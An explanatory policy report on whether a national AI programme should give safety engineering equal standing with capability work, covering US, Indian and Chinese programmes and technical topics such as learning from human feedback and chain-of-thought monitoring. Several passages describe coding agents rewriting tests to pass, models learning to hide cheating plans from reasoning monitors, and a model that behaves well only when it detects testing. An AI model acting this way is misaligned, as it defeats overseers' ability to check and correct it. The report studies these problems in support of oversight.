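# Whether a national AI programme should combine safety engineering and capability development in one mission

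## What a national AI programme is and what has been proposed

A national AI programme is a government-led effort, usually with private companies, to develop advanced artificial intelligence for national ends. Since 2024, an advisory commission of the US Congress and several writers have proposed or predicted such a programme for the United States, in most cases with the aim of reaching the most powerful forms of AI before China. Any state with enough money, electricity and technical talent could face the same choice.

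A national AI programme would fund work to make AI more powerful, and someone would also have to keep the resulting systems under control. A government could give both jobs to one programme under one leadership, which is called a combined mission here. It could instead have the programme build the systems and leave control to a separate body, such as a regulator or a testing institute. It could also decide not to start a programme, on the ground that a state-backed push for powerful AI would create dangers that no way of organising the programme could contain.

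### The basic terms

Capability development is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. Examples include training a model with ten times the computing power used for its predecessor and finding a better way to reward a model for correct mathematical proofs.

Safety engineering is work to make AI systems behave as intended, stay under human control and fail without catastrophe. For example, an engineer might build a monitor that watches an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) and cuts the agent off when it tries to reach machines outside its assignment.

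Security means protecting models, data and facilities against theft, sabotage and spying. The usual example is protecting a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, for instance by encrypting the file that holds them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Policy documents often put safety and security in one phrase, but a programme can achieve one without the other. A thief can copy a model that behaves perfectly, and a model may still do damage on its owner's computers even if no outsider can reach it.

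Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. If the agent rewrites the tests so that they always pass, it has followed the instruction literally but hasn't produced the working program the programmer wanted. Much of safety engineering deals with alignment, but it also includes monitors, access limits and emergency shutdowns, which would still be useful if nobody ever solved alignment.

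Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single AGI could audit a company's accounts, draft a legal brief and design a laboratory experiment, each about as well as a competent professional. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have been far better than the best human players for decades, and a superintelligence would have that kind of advantage in physics, military planning and persuasion too.

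A recent US executive order has made this vocabulary harder to follow. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, under which federal agencies replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites and reports, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). A federal announcement about super intelligence may therefore concern an ordinary chip-design tool. This report uses the term in its technical sense, except in official names.

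### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal is the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on what trade and economic relations with China mean for American security. Its 12 members approved the report unanimously, but the Commission has no power to make policy.

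The Commission also recommended two specific measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Federal agencies ordinarily depend on annual appropriations, and a company will hesitate to build a data centre for a customer that may lose its funding the next year. Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. This is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which requires suppliers to fill rated orders before unrated ones. A manufacturer of chips or electrical transformers would have to fill the AI programme's DX orders before commercial orders and most military ones.

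The Commission gave little other detail. It named no agency to run the programme, no budget and no date, and it did not settle who would own the resulting systems.

The Commission also did not mention AI safety, either in this recommendation or anywhere else in its ten key recommendations and its six on emerging technologies. Its list does mention safety, but in connection with consumer goods sold online, test certificates for medical devices and transponders on ships. The omission may not mean much in such a short passage, and Congress could add safety to the statute it would have to write before any programme could begin. But as written, the proposal is only for capability development. The provisions it does include, for contracts, funding and priority over materials, all serve speed.

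The Commission's definition of AGI makes the gap more serious. It starts with the usual definition, systems as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains, but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is much closer to superintelligence. Read literally, the Commission asked Congress to race to build systems more capable than any of the people who would have to supervise them, and did not address supervision.

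On the day the recommendation appeared, the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, raised a different objection, that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The executive summary gives this complaint some support. In it, the Commission credited the United States with the lead in AI models and total computing power, and the United States and like-minded countries with an advantage in advanced chips. It judged that China was having mixed success. It pointed to numerous Chinese efforts to develop advanced models, some led by the government and others "ostensibly private", but described no Chinese crash programme to build AGI. These findings show that the two countries compete in AI, but not that China is racing to build AGI, and the case for a Manhattan Project to get there first depends heavily on such a race.

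Washington was nonetheless receptive to the idea. Introducing an interview with two of the commissioners, Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little intention in Congress or the administration to regulate the AI industry. If that is right, a programme started then would have had few outside rules to rely on, so its safety would have depended on its own design.

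It is unclear whether the Commission still holds this position. Its key recommendations of 2025, as listed in The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, start with a single federal body for export controls and sanctions and include a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030. The Tribune does not mention an AGI programme among them. But one recommendation, on the race with China in advanced technologies including AI, is in a classified annex, so the programme's absence from the public list is weak evidence that the Commission has dropped it. The Commission's report for 2026 suggests that it still perceives the threat that led to its 2024 proposal. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the report found that China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and judged that Chinese chipmakers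 still lag well behind. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, highlighted cyber operations against American infrastructure and AI-enhanced influence campaigns.

### A forecast, and a different model

Five months before the Commission reported, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. It was more a forecast than a plan. He thought the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone in Washington wanted one yet.

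Aschenbrenner argued that AI had improved at a fairly steady rate as companies added computing power and better methods, and that if the trend held, AGI was plausible by 2027. AGI systems could then take over AI research and quickly develop superintelligence. He thought that once officials understood the military implications, they would not leave the work to start-ups, whose defences against Chinese espionage he considered hopeless. He expected something short of outright nationalisation, perhaps a joint venture among AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with the core researchers working from a secure site.

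Aschenbrenner's forecast gives safety a role that the Commission's proposal does not. He considered the alignment of superintelligent systems an unsolved problem, and he argued that a comfortable lead over China would give the United States time to work on it. On his account, the race and the safety work support each other, provided that the leader uses its lead to work on safety. His forecast requires continued progress, official alarm, and a government decision to take charge instead of regulating from outside. By December 2026 the US government had announced no project of the kind he described, though his forecast runs to the end of 2028.

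In April 2025, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) set out the fullest alternative to the Manhattan model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They agree that American leadership in AGI is vital and do not object to a large national effort in itself, but they would model it on the civilian Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. By their figures, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4 percent of US output a year, or about $100 billion at today's scale. But the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one weapon, whereas Apollo was public and produced technology with many uses.

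They argue that a secret military programme would concentrate power and feed public suspicion, and that people do not adopt technology they distrust. Their example is American nuclear power, which by their count caused 11 deaths in 70 years but still lost public support, because people associated it with weapons and feared invisible radiation. They also argue that a Manhattan-style race would be a contest in building data centres and power stations, at which China excels. They cite its plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and its yearly expansion of generating capacity, which is five times America's. Finally, they expect AGI to work like a general-purpose technology, not a "wonder weapon" that wins by existing, so the advantage would go to the country that applies it most widely.

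The nuclear example is the weakest of these, since construction costs, which secrecy cannot explain, also held reactors back. The argument about wide use is stronger, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission itself later supplied material for it. Its *Two Loops* (2026) describes how Chinese open models, which need less computing power to deploy, spread through the country's factories and bring back industrial data that no rival has. Controls on training chips may not prevent that advantage, and beating China to AGI may not either.

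Chessen and Martell set seven objectives for an Apollo-style programme:

1. Spread AI through American society, with public education and advisory offices for small businesses on the pattern of agricultural extension services.
2. Pursue civilian uses with measurable benefits, such as personalised teaching, health care and cyber defence.
3. Fund lines of research that companies neglect, in case today's dominant methods are not the best route to AGI.
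4. Invest heavily in evidence-based safety and security research.
5. Build a national data infrastructure, including data from robots and records of how human experts solve problems.
6. Expand energy production quickly, above all clean sources such as nuclear fission.
7. Conduct careful diplomacy to avoid a dangerous escalation with China.

Unlike the Commission's proposal, this one includes safety research in the mission, but only as one aim of seven. Chessen and Martell argue that models that may cost $100 billion to train by 2027 are national assets that need protection from theft and manipulation, that serious accidents would damage public trust and slow adoption, and that the government must test for threats to national security. These reasons are sensible, but most of them treat safety as a means to the programme's other goals. Chessen and Martell do not discuss what should happen when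 safety conflicts with those goals, for instance when a safety team wants six more months and a Chinese laboratory appears to be three months behind. The seventh objective also contains a tension, because Apollo was itself a race against a rival state, and an openly declared American drive to lead the world in AGI may not reassure Beijing much more than a secret one.

### What exists: the Genesis Mission

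In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created the Genesis Mission and put the Department of Energy in charge. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the mission was compared with the Manhattan Project when it was launched. The two are alike mostly in ambition. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*, the department describes a platform that connects supercomputers, AI systems, experimental facilities and scientific datasets, and is intended to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years.

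The Genesis Mission aims to apply AI to science and engineering, not to build AGI. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that discussion of the mission had become too centred on AI, when "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering". The mission's projects fit that description. Twelve of them shared $159 million in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. In one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of its demonstration fusion device. In another, Fermilab, a particle-physics laboratory, wants to cut some chip-design work from months to minutes. In a third, researchers in San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures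 fivefold to train models on it.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission grew from 26 scientific challenges in February 2026 to 33 by July, when other agencies joined. The new challenges include using AI agents to design weapons components faster, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The department received more than 5,000 proposals and had started 297 projects from them by November, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The mission's company partners include Microsoft, Google, AMD, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

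Money is the main constraint. The participating agencies (FedScoop counted about 15 in November and 20 in July) have committed more than $5 billion, and industry has added $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and similar help. The agencies' total is about a twentieth of what one year of Apollo would cost at today's scale. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of roughly $468 million for Genesis work, and in late November the department was operating on stopgap funding due to expire on December 11.

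The Genesis Mission is a national AI programme in the broad sense, since the government leads, companies take part, and the ends are national. But it mostly applies AI, including models that private companies have developed, and leaves the development of more general capabilities to those companies. Its protective measures reflect this focus. Gil told FedScoop that his teams had staged AI-driven attacks on their own systems from the first day to test the defences, which is a security measure. On the wider risks of scaling AI up fast, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that he believes advances in fusion and quantum computing will win over people who are worried. That response, which addresses benefits rather than risks, may be enough for a while in a mission that helps chemists and grid engineers. It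 becomes less adequate as agents begin to run whole experiments, or to design parts of weapons, with less human checking.

Genesis has put in place much of what an AGI programme would need, including federal supercomputers, contracts with the leading AI companies and a director with a claim on many agencies' budgets. A later administration that wanted an AGI programme could expand Genesis, but it would inherit an organisation in which safety engineering has no visible standing.

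### What exists: the Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement followed a White House meeting at which leading AI companies accepted a voluntary framework of safety controls and outside audits. The Force is a policy task force that has no laboratories and will not build AI systems.

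Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives the fullest account of the Force's membership and charter, though it relies on press reports because the White House had released little. Clayton chairs the Force. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, previously the administration's AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

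Under the reported charter, the Force is to examine AI risks in finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and threats to biosecurity and the water supply. It is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. It has 120 days to report to the president and his chief of staff, which gives it until early February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the potential harm from too much regulation.

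This makes one small body responsible for both the risks of AI and the effort to lead in it. In a statement quoted by STL.News, Trump put leadership first, saying the Force coordinates the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He has also pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, and the Federal Reserve. Both regulators have legal powers over the firms they oversee, while the Force can only recommend such powers.

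Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authorisation from Congress. Genesis has the same weakness. Both exist by presidential order, and a president can end them the same way, whereas the Commission had asked for a programme that Congress would establish and pay for. Gil, who calls Genesis a decade-long endeavour, told FedScoop that it cannot succeed at the intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

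## What it would mean for safety to be co-equal

Congress could declare safety an equal part of a national AI programme in one sentence of a statute, and the programme might then run exactly as it would have without that sentence. Safety counts as co-equal only if it matches capability in the mission's goal, its resources and its authority. Five questions test for this:

1. Goal: does an unsafe success count as a failure?
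2. Resources: does safety work get the money, staff and computing power it needs as reliably as capability work does?
3. Authority: who can stop a training run?
4. Reporting line: who appoints and dismisses the head of safety?
5. Schedule: does the deadline move when safety work is late?

### The five tests

Suppose a programme trains a model that beats every performance target, but its engineers cannot show that anyone could shut the model down. If the director can still tell Congress that the mission succeeded, safety is not part of the goal. President Kennedy made safety part of Apollo's goal by asking the country to land a man on the Moon and return him safely to Earth, so a landing that stranded the crew would have been a failure. The Commission's 2024 recommendation does not make safety part of the goal, because a programme that acquired an AGI nobody could control would still have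 done what the Commission asked.

Equal budgets would be a poor test of whether safety and capability work are equally resourced, since the two cost different amounts. A large training run can cost billions of dollars, while a team that writes monitoring software mostly needs salaries. A better test is how often each side lacks the resources it needs. If capability teams get nine-tenths of the computing time they request and safety teams get a third, the two are not co-equal, whatever their budgets. Someone has to check the requests, because teams can inflate them. Computing power also has to be counted separately from money, because a researcher with a generous grant still cannot test a frontier model without processors to run it on. In 2023, OpenAI pledged computing power rather than dollars to alignment research.

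Stop authority is the power to halt a training run or a deployment and keep it halted. It means little if the director can restart the run the next day. It also matters whether runs need the safety team's approval to start. If they go ahead unless someone objects, they can start before the team has finished its tests. Requiring approval gives the builders a reason to help the team finish.

The reporting line determines whether the head of safety can use that authority without risking her career. A capability director who can dismiss her or decide her promotion does not need to overrule her, because she will know which objections could put her job at risk. Having someone outside the programme appoint her, such as an independent board, removes much of this pressure.

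Deadlines can also undermine a strong safety team. Engineers cannot fully test a model until they have trained it, so much of the testing comes late, and earlier delays shorten it. If a programme plans six months of tests, finishes training three months late and keeps its launch date, the safety team loses half its testing time, even though nobody decided to cut safety.

### Equal weight or a limit

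The goal test has a formal side, because there are two quite different ways to write safety into an objective. Let C be a score for the capability that a project would produce, and S a score for its safety. A programme that treats safety as a weighted aim picks the project with the highest value of

wC + (1 − w)S

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of capability. At w = 0.5 the two aims have equal weight, which is the most literal meaning of "co-equal". But each extra point of capability then makes up for a lost point of safety. For other weights, a point of capability makes up for w/(1 − w) points of safety. Enough capability can therefore buy off any loss of safety.

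A programme can instead treat safety as a limit. The government sets a ceiling in advance on the probability that a project causes a catastrophe, and the programme picks the project that offers the most capability among those below the ceiling. It rejects any project above the ceiling, however much capability that project offers.

The two readings diverge in an invented example where a programme can afford one of three projects. The safety score starts at 100 and drops 10 points for each percentage point of risk, and the risk ceiling r is 1 percent.

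| Project | Capability (C) | Risk | Safety (S) | Weighted score at w = 0.5 | Risk below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 90 | 3% | 70 | 80 | No |
| Steady | 60 | 0.5% | 95 | 77.5 | Yes |
| Small | 20 | 0.1% | 99 | 59.5 | Yes |

With equal weights the programme chooses Sprint. With the limit it chooses Steady, because Sprint is too risky and Small is less capable.

Steady wins at any weight on capability between about 0.09 and 0.45, so a defender of weights could reply that w was too high. At w = 0.4, for instance, Steady scores 81 and Sprint 78. But if a better training method then raises Sprint's capability from 90 to 100 with no change in its risk, Sprint scores 82 and wins again. Lowering the weight only increases the capability gain needed to outweigh a given loss of safety, and a programme whose purpose is to increase capability will keep producing gains.

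The protection a limit gives depends on the number, who chooses it and how the government applies it. A government that set r at 5 percent would get Sprint under either reading. Twenty independent projects that each carry a 1 percent risk have about an 18 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe, so a limit on each project is no substitute for one on the whole programme. And nobody can measure the risk of a new AI system to a fraction of a percent. If the experts' estimate for Steady ranges from 0.1 to 3 percent, someone still needs the authority to decide whether the project passes.

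One could also fairly object that a limit on risk puts safety above capability instead of making them equal. Apollo suggests an answer, since it would have failed too if its astronauts had stayed safely on the ground. A co-equal mission can set a minimum for capability as well as a limit on risk, and it fails if it doesn't meet both. With a minimum of 50 in the example, Sprint fails on risk, Small fails on capability, and only Steady succeeds. When no project meets both conditions, the programme should wait, because it can still succeed later but cannot undo a catastrophe.

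A weighted score is still useful for comparing projects that meet the limit. Under a limit alone, reducing risk further once it is below r earns no credit, so the programme has little reason to fund research that would make the next system safer. A sensible design would exclude projects that break the limit, then weigh safety and capability among the rest.

### Half the budget or a veto

Safety's share of a programme's resources can differ from its share of authority. For example, two programmes might each spend $20 billion a year. One gives safety $10 billion but no power to stop anything. The other gives safety $1 billion and the power to veto any training run or release, without the director being able to override it.

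With half the programme's budget, safety staff can gain the knowledge to build monitors, invent better tests and repair flaws. Capability teams will gladly adopt repairs that don't set back their own work. But the funding doesn't ensure that the programme will adopt a repair that sets back capability work, or wait when no repair exists and the safety team advises waiting, because the director can still go ahead against its advice.

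The veto programme secures that outcome, at least for dangers its safety staff know about. But a small staff will miss more of these dangers than a large one, and will often have to approve or block systems it has not properly examined. If it blocks too many, Congress or the president will probably take the veto away.

Let d be the chance that the safety team detects a dangerous flaw, and s the chance that a detected flaw leads to a repair or a halt. The programme then avoids harm from the flaw with probability d × s. If half the budget gives d = 0.9 but the lack of a veto leaves s at 0.3, the programme deals with 27 percent of its dangerous flaws. If 5 percent of the budget gives d = 0.3 and a veto raises s to 1, it deals with 30 percent. These values are guesses, so the near tie is not meaningful, but multiplying the two chances shows why neither money nor authority achieves much alone.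 Either programme would reach 90 percent if it added what it lacks. The half-budget programme would need a veto, which would cause delay but need no extra money, while the veto programme would need another $9 billion a year.

If a government could give its safety team only a veto or a large research budget, the veto is probably the better choice. A veto can bring in resources, because builders who need approval will pay for the tests that might win it, but a large research budget does not bring authority in the same way. The case for the veto is weaker if only expensive research can find the worst flaws. For example, a small safety team would in good faith approve a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

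### Pillars, constraints and safety-first missions

Governments have more familiar ways to include safety, and officials can easily describe them as co-equality. One is a research pillar, which is one line of work among several, with its own budget and projects. Safety research is a pillar in the Apollo-style proposal, where it is one of seven objectives. A pillar may be large enough to pass the resources test, but its researchers produce findings and tools that other people decide whether to use.

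An outside constraint is a limit that someone else enforces, such as a regulator that can refuse permission for a release. Formally it resembles the limit described above, since the programme maximises capability while keeping risk below r. But unlike builders in a co-equal programme, builders who answer to a regulator have no duty to look for dangers it has not thought of, and they have a reason to spend as little time and money as possible satisfying it. An outside regulator does pass the reporting-line test easily, because the programme's director cannot dismiss it.

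A safety-first mission exists to reduce risk, and it develops capability only as far as that work requires. Its engineers might train a model just strong enough to test a new monitor on. In the example it would choose Small, or no project at all. Unlike a co-equal mission, it would not count a modest level of capability as a failure.

### India's safety pillar

The tests are easy to apply to the IndiaAI Mission because the government has published the budget for each part. India's cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years, or roughly $1.2 billion (a crore is ten million). *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, lists the allocations for seven pillars. The "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar receives 20.46 crore, about 0.2 percent of the total. Computing capacity receives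 4,563.36 crore, 223 times as much, and overheads and contingency receive five times as much as safety. *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), published in the Financial Express more than two years later, lists the same allocations.

Safety's 0.2 percent share of the budget is only a rough guide to the resources it receives. Academic researchers can rent the mission's subsidised processors, so safety projects may use computing power that does not appear in the pillar's budget. Spending has also fallen far short of the plan. According to the Financial Express, the whole mission spent 19.25 crore in the fiscal year that ended in March 2025, less than the safety pillar's five-year allocation. Safety's share of the money spent could be well above or below 0.2 percent.

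The other tests give a clearer result. The cabinet's announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, promises tools for safe and ethical AI, but describes the mission as a way to catalyse AI innovation. It does not count an unsafe model as a failure. A later parliamentary answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), lists what the pillar should produce: tools, guidelines, governance frameworks and self-assessment checklists for innovators. Developers who fill in these checklists judge their own work, and the answer gives nobody the power to stop them. The mission is combined in structure, since one organisation, the IndiaAI Independent Business Division, implements all of it, but the ministry describes no separate safety leadership and no deadline that depends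 on safety work.

The pillar is also narrower than safety engineering. Its first eight projects include work on bias in health-care systems, on privacy and on "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. None of the eight titles mentions keeping a powerful system under human control. Press Information Bureau (2025) announced five more projects, chosen from over 400 proposals, and emphasised resilience testing and bias audits.

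This is not necessarily negligent, because the mission mostly helps start-ups and universities to rent processors and train modest models. One of its newest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters and is nowhere near the frontier. A government has little reason to make safety co-equal in a programme whose products are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The proportions will matter more if India's ambitions grow. The New Indian Express' *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0* reported that the minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said a second phase would receive more money but gave no breakdown. He has also promised a consultation paper on AI regulation that will cover safety, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* (2026). If legislation follows, the mission will have its own safety research pillar and also face outside regulation.

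### China's principle of development and security

China's outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*) includes a principle that sounds much closer to co-equality. The last of its six principles for economic and social policy is 坚持统筹发展和安全, roughly "pursue development and security together". The country is to strengthen security as it develops and seek development in secure conditions.

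The Chinese word for security here, 安全 (*anquan*), also means safety. The outline uses it for national security in one chapter and for public safety in another. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, uses it for AI safety, cybersecurity and data security in a single sentence. A translator has to choose an English word each time, and the choice can make a policy on espionage look like a policy on alignment, or the reverse. The ambiguity could also let an agency claim to have met its duty of *anquan* by protecting data centres and filtering forbidden content, while doing nothing about models that might escape their operators' control.

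The principle also covers far more than AI. The outline's security targets include grain output and energy production. As a rule for decisions, the principle has elements of both a weighted aim and a limit. The verb 统筹 means to plan for several things as a whole, which suggests weighing them. But the principle also requires "bottom-line thinking", the official phrase for preparing for the worst case and holding a minimum position, which is closer to a limit. The outline specifies neither the weight nor the limit. It assumes that development and security support each other, so it gives an official no guidance when a faster training run is also riskier.

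The chapters on AI are more specific. They call for more efficient training methods and for exploring paths to AGI. They also call for algorithm registration, safety assessments and management of AI risks over a system's whole life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) found the plan surprisingly detailed on safety for such a document, but noted that the only concrete harms the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

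These chapters assign no budget to safety, name no official who can halt a training run and make no development goal depend on completing safety work. They mostly constrain AI companies from outside, with firms building systems and state agencies registering and assessing them. This constraint is less independent than it would be in a country with a separation of powers, because the outline's first principle is the overall leadership of the Communist Party. CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) explains that the Party's Central Committee adopted its proposal for the plan in October 2025 and that the legislature's task was to turn it into a more detailed outline. Builders and regulators ultimately answer to the same leaders, who could very quickly make safety a high priority or stop treating it as one.

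Some Chinese officials have gone further than the plan. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, especially emphasized safety at the legislature's 2026 session and said that AI must remain under people's control, according to aisafetychina. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed that several departments jointly manage AI emergencies and hold regular drills. His proposal would let officials act together once something had gone wrong, but stop authority also has to work before an emergency, when a safety team has doubts about a run.

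## Whether safety work can be separated from capability work

The technical case for a combined mission is that training shapes much of what a model will tend to do, so an engineer who sees only the finished model has few ways to change it. Some faults appear only in the newest models or come from how a developer trained a particular model, so anyone who studies those faults needs the models and the training records. It seems to follow that safety engineers must work inside the capability effort, and that a government would get worse safety work if it put them in a separate body.

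Both premises are largely true, but the conclusion also depends on a third, that outsiders can't get the access insiders have. Whether that is true depends on the work. A company can give a model or a set of records to someone it doesn't employ, but it can't so easily let that person change a training run.

### What training decides

Developers can add some protections after a model is built. For example, a company can filter out requests to a chatbot for weapon designs, or limit which files an agent may open. These measures do not change the model's own tendencies, many of which form during reinforcement learning, when a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. A coding agent that gets full marks after rewriting its tests will learn to rewrite them, which researchers call reward hacking.

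OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for this stage. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommended cleaning the training tasks, partly by hand, and tuning the graders to penalise models that exploit their test environment. A grader is the program, often another AI model, that scores each attempt. A regulator could require these measures, but only people who control the tasks and graders could carry them out.

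Safety work can require access to the newest models. When OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff a model that could work on one problem for a long time, the model behaved in ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, wrote new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole work sessions. An outside laboratory with the previous year's model would probably not have seen these failures, because the newer model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions.

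### Learning from human feedback

The best-known example of safety work inside a capability effort is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model that has only learned to predict text is an awkward assistant, and may answer a question with a list of similar questions. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used human judgments to turn one such model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

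1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to each of a further set of prompts, and contractors ranked the answers from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much a person would like an answer.
3. The first model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training process adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

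The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It estimates the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b as

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 percent. The third step then maximises, on average,

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model from the first step, and β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from it. Without the penalty, the model would find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

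Contractors preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. InstructGPT's training method initially lowered scores on some standard language tests, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

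OpenAI's use of human rankings to improve GPT-3 supports combining safety and capability work, because it required the model's weights and the ability to retrain it. It also shows why the two are hard to account for separately. Contractors ranked whole answers, so one score rewarded truthfulness, politeness and competence together. The same spending produced a safer model and a much better product, and OpenAI could have charged all of it to either a safety budget or a capability budget.

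### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

A more recent training choice affects safety without making the model more useful. Current reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read those steps and catch, for example, an agent's plan to cheat on its tests. Monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*.

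If a grader also reads a model's reasoning and takes off points whenever the model writes that it will cheat, the model can raise its score by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Training reinforces whichever response scores well, and if the model merely stops mentioning the plan, a monitor loses its evidence. For this reason, OpenAI's September guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express.

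Developers can break this rule by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that graders saw the models' reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which offered evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitoring. The case fits the argument for working inside a developer, since someone with only the finished models could not have known what the graders saw. But an outside group could still check OpenAI's analysis once the company had disclosed the problem.

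Other training decisions affect how far a monitor can trust the reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured this indirectly, by testing how well a model solves problems without writing any steps and how well it can control the content of the steps it writes. Models that were better at predicting text, and models with certain architectural changes, reasoned better without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the steps. OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

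Eight months earlier, researchers at three universities and OpenAI had found nearly the reverse for reinforcement learning. In their tests, training on problems with checkable answers cut a model's control over its reasoning to less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about how to write its reasoning only 0.3 percent of the time when that reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. The effect may depend on details of the training, and researchers who can vary those details are best placed to test whether it does.

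Capability teams choose architectures and training data to make models faster and more accurate, but the same choices may also make a model harder to monitor. If they do, a safety engineer has to take part in the decision, because the programme may have spent billions of dollars on the model by the time a separate body receives it. This is the strongest argument for putting safety engineers inside the capability effort.

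### Automated alignment researchers

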